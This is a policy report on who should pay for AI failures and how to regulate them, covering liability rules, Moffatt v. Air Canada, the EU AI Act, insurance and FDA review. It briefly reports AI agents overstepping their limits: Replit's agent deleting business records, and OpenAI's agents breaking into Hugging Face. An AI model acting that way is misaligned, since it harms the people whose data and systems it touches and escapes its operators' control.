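A verifier can tell a shop that its agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, but the shop has little reason to act on the finding if its customers bear the loss. Supporters of liability want the law to make whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply pay for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. It would then pay for prevention wherever that cost less than the harm, without an official telling it which precautions to take. Htin applies the idea to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* and argues that a developer can usually make a model easier to oversee for less than its customers would together spend on overseeing it.

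### Three rules for deciding who pays

Under negligence, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). A company can be negligent even if it follows common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo, so the court found a breach of the duty of care. An AI company that skips a cheap precaution can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals skip it too.

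Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. The injured person still has to prove the defect.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. An AI agent is neither a legal person nor an employee, so this rule applies only by analogy. A court might ask whether a human clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless.

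Suppose a company uses an agent to send its customers 10,000 payments a month, and each payment that goes to the wrong account costs a customer $1,000. The company can choose among four levels of checking:

| Checking | Monthly cost | Wrong payments | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Software compares names with account numbers | $10,000 | 40 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
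| Software, plus a person who reviews unusual payments | $25,000 | 15 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Software, plus people who review every payment | $80,000 | 5 | $5,000 | $85,000 |

Reviewing unusual payments gives the lowest total. A company that never has to compensate anyone would choose no checks at all.

Under negligence, a court using Hand's formula would expect the company to review unusual payments, because doing so costs an extra $15,000 and prevents $25,000 in losses. It would not expect the company to review every payment, because that costs another $55,000 and prevents only $10,000 more in losses. The company therefore spends $25,000 in total, and its customers bear the remaining $15,000 in losses.

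Under strict liability, the company chooses the same checks but also pays the $15,000, for a total of $40,000. Now suppose a careful clerk would also have made a third of the mistakes, perhaps because customers supplied the wrong account number. Under vicarious liability, the company still chooses the same checks but pays for only ten of the 15 remaining mistakes, for a total of $35,000.

So in theory both rules produce the same amount of checking. In practice, negligence works well only if the court can reconstruct the table, whereas strict liability requires only that the company know the figures. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for a better check that no court has heard of. Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability for unforeseeable failures would burden innovation and might stifle open-source development. The worry about open-source developers is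 reasonable, since many of them earn nothing from their software. But the $15,000 loss occurs under both rules, and under negligence the customers pay it.

Whether people claim may matter more than the choice of liability rule. If only one customer in five recovers anything, a strictly liable company would spend $10,000 on software and expect to pay $8,000 in damages. Adding the reviewer would raise its total from $18,000 to $28,000, so it wouldn't hire one, and it would make the same choice under negligence.

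### Contracts along the supply chain

Which party is the cheapest cost avoider depends on what went wrong. If a model misreads account numbers, the developer can fix it once for everybody. If the fix costs $2 million and saves 500 deployers from each spending $15,000 a month on reviewers, it pays for itself in about eight days. The integrator can more easily add an idempotency key that stops a refund from going out twice, and only the shop can easily notice that its agent is using last year's refund policy.

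Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, says frontier developers use their contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that can barely test the model, let alone repair it. These companies could in principle demand a lower price for accepting the risk, but they would need to know how large it was, and developers seldom publish the figures needed to estimate it.

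A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such clauses and allow joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full sum from any company responsible. If an agent sends $8,000 of a customer's money to a stranger and the integrator is bankrupt, she could recover all of it from the developer or the shop, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. This is hard on a company that was only slightly at fault, but the companies chose to do business with one another, and the customer had no say in that.

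A disclaimer in a contract between two companies doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. Customers who clicked "I agree" are in a weaker position, though consumer law in many countries overrides unfair terms.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests made after the trip.

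Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. No evidence suggests that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline still refused the refund.

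Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and appeared without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

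Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of the website more than another, or have to check one against the other. The airline's last defence was its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The case therefore left open whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

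On 14 February 2024, Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the false answer. Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were probably C$10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used C$1,630.36.

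The ruling is encouraging for customers but settles less than its fame suggests. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers did not discuss how often the chatbot was wrong or what testing would have been reasonable, and Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Finding negligence mainly because the answer was wrong comes close to strict liability. If another company built the chatbot, it played no part in the case.

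### Proving the cause, and Europe's new rules

Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, but a person whose house floods after an AI system switches off the heating may have no comparable evidence. The logs belong to the manufacturer, running the system again may give a different result, and the developer may have replaced the model since.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals with this problem for some kinds of harm. It defines software as a product and will cover products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Under its recitals, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, even if customers reach the software only through the internet. An older product stays under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies it, which a software update can do.

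A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings don't cure a defect. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the fault.

The owner of the flooded house could proceed like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. The court can limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
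2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the flood if floods are typical of that defect.
4. If the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the flood, is likely.
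5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

She can sue the manufacturer of the heating system, the maker of a defective AI component, or both, and no contract can limit what they owe her. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers will probably use it when large models fail in strange ways. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

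The Directive would not have helped Moffatt. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally, but it excludes purely financial losses. It also excludes discrimination as such, so a tenant whom a landlord rejected on a chatbot's advice would have no claim under it. It would not cover the business records that Replit's agent deleted either, because they were professional data. Europe's new law therefore changes very little for most office work.

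The proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law on claims based on fault, might have filled part of this gap. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal and formally did so that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. A European passenger in Moffatt's position still has to rely on national law.

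### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Courts have started to accept that an AI system can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

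States are also suing developers themselves. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says this puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk, and calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had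 singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

Public nuisance law protects the community as a whole, so California can ask for a court order without first finding a customer who lost money. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, other developers will find it harder to argue that no reasonable company would have guarded against a similar attack. Under the order, a judge would decide which safeguards are adequate, though few judges have any training in this.

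The AI LEAD Act of 2025, one of several federal rules proposed by members of Congress, would allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask the court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Dismissal is sensible when the model is at fault, but it would be a poor outcome when a shop had loaded the wrong refund policy, unless courts treated this as misuse.

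The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create another duty of care and override state AI laws. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help people whom a market between vendors and customers neglects.

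Democrats will control Congress from January and plan to pursue liability bills. But Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that any such bill is unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, though Democrats might attach AI provisions to bills that have to pass every year.

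### Insurers as private regulators

A company that fears a lawsuit can buy insurance, and the insurer then has its own reasons to prevent failures. Suppose an insurer charges $60,000 a year to cover a payment agent, but only $35,000 if the payment software enforces a spending limit. The client will install the limit if it costs less than $25,000 a year. Htin points out that such premiums lead companies to weigh a precaution's cost against the expected harm it prevents, as Hand's formula requires, without a trial.

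Insurers can also set conditions. A policy might cover deleted data only if the client keeps test and live databases separate and has shown that it can restore a backup. An inspector can check this before the policy starts, perhaps against a standard such as AIUC-1. Under most policies, the client also pays the first part of any loss, which gives it a reason to stay careful. An insurer with hundreds of clients may notice a pattern of failures that each client would dismiss as bad luck.

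The case for insurance depends on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that companies that don't expect to be liable have no reason to insure against harm to others. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If only one victim in five recovers anything, the premium will reflect about a fifth of the harm.

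Many insurers first responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several types of professional and management liability policy. A business that renews its policy without reading the new wording could unknowingly lose protection.

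Other insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of some AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims arising from mistakes by chatbots and similar tools. That policy pays out only if the system performs worse than the insurer initially expected. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and is still right 95% of the time, the business pays for the other 5% itself. This is a sound way to insure against a decline in performance, but the wrong answer given to a customer such as Moffatt could easily be among the 5%. The policy also requires a trustworthy measurement of the starting error rate.

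### The person who takes the blame

Companies often put a person in charge of approving what an AI system does. That person can end up taking the blame for a system they had little power to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a settlement with her family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. She shared the blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually worked, which people do badly. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, every participant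 followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

Better models can make the overseer's job harder. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong, someone who reviews them all sees about 100 errors. If the next model errs once in 10,000 payments, the reviewer sees about one error a month and will probably have stopped looking carefully by the time it appears.

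When an employee overseeing an AI system is careless, vicarious liability usually makes the employer pay the damages, so the employee mostly risks dismissal, loss of a professional licence, or prosecution. The employer may also cite the employee's approval of the system's output as evidence that it took reasonable care. Courts could reject that argument unless the employer showed that the employee had the time, information and authority to stop a mistake. The employer could prove this by inserting known errors into the review queue and recording how many its employees caught.

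Htin would hold deployers negligent if they relied on a human overseer without designing the job around human attention. For instance, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a software risk score, and hospital staff would practise on cases the diagnostic AI got wrong. Htin would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it had followed a recognised standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The presumption is a good idea, but the exception is too generous because that standard sets no maximum error rate. California's legislators dropped a similar protection for certified developers from SB 813.

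### Slow courts, shared failures and empty bank accounts

Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812, and a claim against a large developer would probably take years. By then the model that caused the damage may no longer exist. Supporters of liability reply that companies change their behaviour when they expect to lose a case, long before a judgment, and that insurers can adjust premiums every year. This is true where the law is fairly clear, as with a false statement on a company's own website, but much less so for a developer's responsibility for what an integrator's agent did, because courts have decided so few such cases.

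Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent it will almost never pay more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes it fail for all of them. The expected payment is still $10 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. The insurer can protect itself by capping the payout on each policy or limiting the number of clients who rely on one model, but the clients then bear the rest of the risk.

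Some losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Kierans and colleagues draw on the example of nuclear power, where a 1957 American law caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certification, which would give developers a strong reason to document their precautions. They acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the damage. Victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses above the cap, so liability alone is a weak defence against a catastrophe.

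A small company can be unable to pay for a loss that is far from catastrophic. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $50,000. The precaution prevents $100,000 of expected harm but saves the start-up only $5,000, because the company can't lose more than it owns. If the law made it insure the full $10 million, the precaution would lower a fair premium by $100,000, and the start-up would have good reason to pay for it. The EU's Directive gives victims other companies to sue and lets member states set up compensation schemes for when the liable company is insolvent. These measures help victims but do little to make the start-up more careful.

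Insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on. They have entered new markets before by offering small amounts of cover at high prices, then adjusting both as claims came in. This is harder with AI, since a developer may replace a model before the claims involving it arrive. An insurer may learn more from how a client limits its agent than from which model the client uses, because safeguards such as tested backups and limits on the refunds an agent can issue can stay in place when the model changes.

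## The case for public regulation

Compensation comes too late for victims who die, such as the woman killed by Uber's self-driving car in Arizona, whose family settled with the company. A bankrupt start-up may pay its victims nothing. Supporters of public regulation argue that when a system can injure people who never chose to use it, a public authority should set requirements before the system goes into use and be able to stop its use afterwards.

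### Harm that money cannot repair

Supporters of public regulation worry about death and serious injury, but also about losses that victims never discover. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and puts anyone with a career break at the bottom. A rejected applicant has no way to compare her ranking with anyone else's. She won't sue, so the employer's insurer has no claim to learn from and no reason to raise the premium. An inspector with the legal power to see all the rankings could find the pattern without waiting for a complaint.

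Delaying a good product also does harm, as defenders of the market point out. Suppose hospitals would use a scan-reading tool for five years, and it has a 90% chance of preventing 50 deaths a year and a 10% chance of causing 200 a year. If a regulator required a trial for the first six months that showed whether the tool was good or bad, the expected saving would be 0.9 × 50 × 4.5, or about 203 lives. If hospitals started at once and never noticed a bad tool, the expected saving would be only 125 lives. But if they noticed after three months and stopped, it would be 220, more than with the trial. With these numbers, the trial saves more lives only if hospitals would take more than about 13 months to notice a bad tool.

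The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest where harm surfaces slowly or not at all, as with the rejected applicants. If someone is monitoring the system, a power to stop it may do more good when harm surfaces quickly.

### Which systems Europe treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most complete attempt to put this view into law. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest alone.

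A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may fall under the Act's Annex III, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises as covering biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

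A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The company selling the system makes that judgment. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Companies have found the boundaries hard to interpret, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines meant to clarify them.

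The Act classifies the software that ranks applicants as high-risk. It doesn't classify the shop's refund agent that way, and it probably wouldn't classify New York's chatbot that way either, because the chatbot answered questions and didn't decide anyone's benefits. If the chatbot ran in Europe, its operator would have to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine. The Act's main protections wouldn't cover the tenants put at risk by the chatbot's advice.

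### Duties before and after sale

The Act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The provider is often the company this report calls the integrator.

The provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and keep the system's performance consistent throughout its life. It must also make the system robust against errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other software interact with it. The system must log events automatically, and the provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If such a rule had covered the heating system in the flooded house, the owner would have had logs to show a court.

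The rules on human oversight require the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this. An employer that gave one recruiter 3,000 rankings to approve in an afternoon would have trouble showing it had complied.

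After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance and report serious incidents. National authorities can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

These duties address the measurement gap more directly than California's laws do, because they cover the product as well as the company's procedures. But the Act leaves the numerical meaning of "appropriate" to be worked out elsewhere, so a ranking tool that misjudges 5% of applicants might or might not comply.

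### When a company can assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, it does this alone, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
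2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the duties on accuracy, logging, oversight and so on.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring after sale, match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the product. No outsider has to look at the ranking software unless an authority later decides to investigate. Supporters of the EU AI Act can reply that a false declaration is an offence and that the provider must keep documents for inspectors to read, which is much more than most buyers get now. But this process is much weaker than the popular idea that Europe approves risky AI before anyone can use it.

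Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, are the exception. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Where those standards don't exist, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that the provider must go to a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national government. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

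AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure. This often involves a notified body too, but manufacturers that could already rely on standards instead may still do so.

### From legal duties to tests

The Act relies on harmonised standards to define what "appropriate" means in practice. The Commission requests these from the European standards bodies, and a joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The Commission then checks each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the duty that the standard covers.

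The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the subjects of the requested standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A good accuracy standard could specify how to choose a measure of error for the ranking software, how many past applications to test it on, and how to report the uncertainty. An inspector could then repeat the maker's test.

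According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a summary by Germany's standards body, the draft risk standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable, since no single error rate would suit both exam marking and border control. But a company could follow the standard faithfully and still choose a level of risk that applicants would never have accepted.

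The standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. In October 2025 they took emergency measures to speed up the work, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

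The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, documents it and controls changes. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a buyer can't use it to find out how often the product fails, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the joint committee and 35 in development, but only EN 18286 carries the presumption of conformity.

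The standard buyers most need, on accuracy and robustness, is further off. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft for January 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, three months later. At the same pace, the committee would have to finish the accuracy standard by early September 2027 for it to have legal effect when the first high-risk rules begin that December. That leaves about eight months to collect comments on the draft and settle disputes, and this committee has met none of its main deadlines so far.

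### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

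| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025; new bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and on child abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has not yet requested standards |
| Disclosure that people are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
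| High-risk systems in the Annex III list | Postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, logging and oversight for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so there is no evidence about whether they work.

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could encourage vendors to launch early and then leave a mediocre product unchanged. Vendors that replace their models every few weeks will probably lose the exemption sooner, although there are bound to be disputes over which changes count as significant.

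The law is also meant to relieve a shortage of assessors. For 18 months from July 2026, notified bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products while they seek full designation. That permission expires in January 2028, six months before the product rules take effect, so it mainly helps manufacturers who request assessment early.

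On the other side, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". White & Case advises clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Both are right that the duties are almost unchanged. No company has yet had to carry them out, so it is hard to judge whether they are excessive.

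### How the FDA regulates medical AI

For experience of a regulator that does examine AI products before sale, one has to look at a single sector. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. It has three routes:

- Under 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Nearly all AI devices take this route.
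- The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Viz.ai's ContaCT, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans, took it in 2018, and later products could then claim equivalence to ContaCT.
- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials.

The FDA also has a way to handle updates, which are a problem for other schemes in this field. Since December 2022, American law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can, for example, retrain the model on scans from a new type of scanner and release the update without applying again, provided it passes the agreed tests. A change outside the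 plan may need a new application. Europe's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale.

The weakness is the evidence the FDA accepts. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for clinical validation, meaning tests on data from real patients, of 521 authorised AI devices. It found none published for 226 (43%). Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. Some of the 226 may have had unpublished tests, and a device that only measures the volume of an organ may not need a trial. But a hospital that took FDA clearance as proof that a device helps patients would often be wrong.

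Recalls are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. An FDA "recall" can be a software correction, so a recalled device was not necessarily withdrawn from use. The recalls may even count in the FDA's favour, because the faults were noticed, had to be reported and were recorded on a public list, and no such list exists for hiring software.

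Claims that a new product is equivalent to an existing one deserve more suspicion for AI than for devices such as surgical clamps. Two programs can have the same purpose and similar average scores but fail on different patients. If each new product needs only to match the last, a whole family of devices can end up relying on a weak first test.

### Reviewing general-purpose models before release

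A general-purpose model has no single use, so regulators can't easily apply a test like the FDA's. Most laws on the largest models instead aim to prevent catastrophes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that they define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and over $1 billion in damage. Europe's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms. In both places, developers' core duty is to write a safety framework, follow it and publish at least part of it.

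The federal government moved towards reviewing models itself after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. The White House considered making review compulsory, but the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June only set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework.

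The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and its sister model Fable, and by this account the ban forced both out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

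OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just seen a rival lose access to its market and was in a poor position to refuse. The secrecy is more worrying than the delay, which lasted less than two weeks. A licence has published criteria, and an applicant who is turned down can go to court. Without these safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was delayed because it was dangerous or because its developer was out of favour, and the administration was already fighting one developer, Anthropic, in court over military contracts.

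The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create an open power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. That would be better for both the government and its critics, since companies could plan for it.

### One AI regulator or several

Supporters of regulation disagree about who should do it. Existing regulators can recognize failures in their own field. The FDA, for example, employs doctors who understand the harm a missed stroke can do. Existing regulators may also have useful legal powers already, such as a bank supervisor's right to inspect a lender's records. Relying on them also spares companies from answering to two authorities for one product.

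The argument for a single AI regulator starts with the supply chain, where one developer's model may end up in a scan reader, a loan assistant and a hiring tool. Three regulators would each have to learn how the model works, and perhaps none would have the power to question its developer. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so spreading them across a dozen agencies is wasteful. Some uses also have no obvious regulator, as New York's business owners found.

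Europe combines sectoral and central regulation, and the July amendments extended both. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's full requirements and into machinery law, which must include equivalent rules by August 2028. They also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for the rest. A national authority that wants the AI Office to act on a system may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

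The evidence favours dividing regulatory work according to expertise. A central body should test models, question their developers and lend its specialists to other regulators, while sector regulators decide how many errors are tolerable in a hospital or a bank. Somebody must also be responsible for uses that no sector regulator covers. The White House prefers to rely on existing regulators, which would work tolerably for medicine and banking but would leave those other uses uncovered.

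### Expertise, speed, cost and capture

Officials usually know less about AI than the companies they supervise. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven observers registered with the standards committee, and that a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. That is a small staff for rules that cover the whole EU, but a regulator doesn't have to build models. It can make the company produce evidence, hire outsiders to check it, and refuse permission when the evidence is poor, as the FDA can. This works only if the regulator sets a demanding standard of proof, and the FDA has often failed to set one.

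Critics are right that Europe has been slow. Its rules for high-risk AI systems will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Much of the delay came from trying to write detailed standards for every sector at once. Change plans avoid some of this delay because the regulator approves the test that an update must pass and doesn't have to review each update. A regulator with the power to suspend products could use it without a technical standard, as long as it had proof that a product was doing serious harm.

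Documentation and testing, like audits, are hardest on small companies, which have fewer customers to share the cost. The July amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the smallest, and extended other relief to somewhat larger companies. White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements stay the same. They should, because a wrongly rejected applicant is no better off if the software came from a ten-person company instead of Microsoft. Governments could reduce the cost without lowering protection by paying for shared test data.

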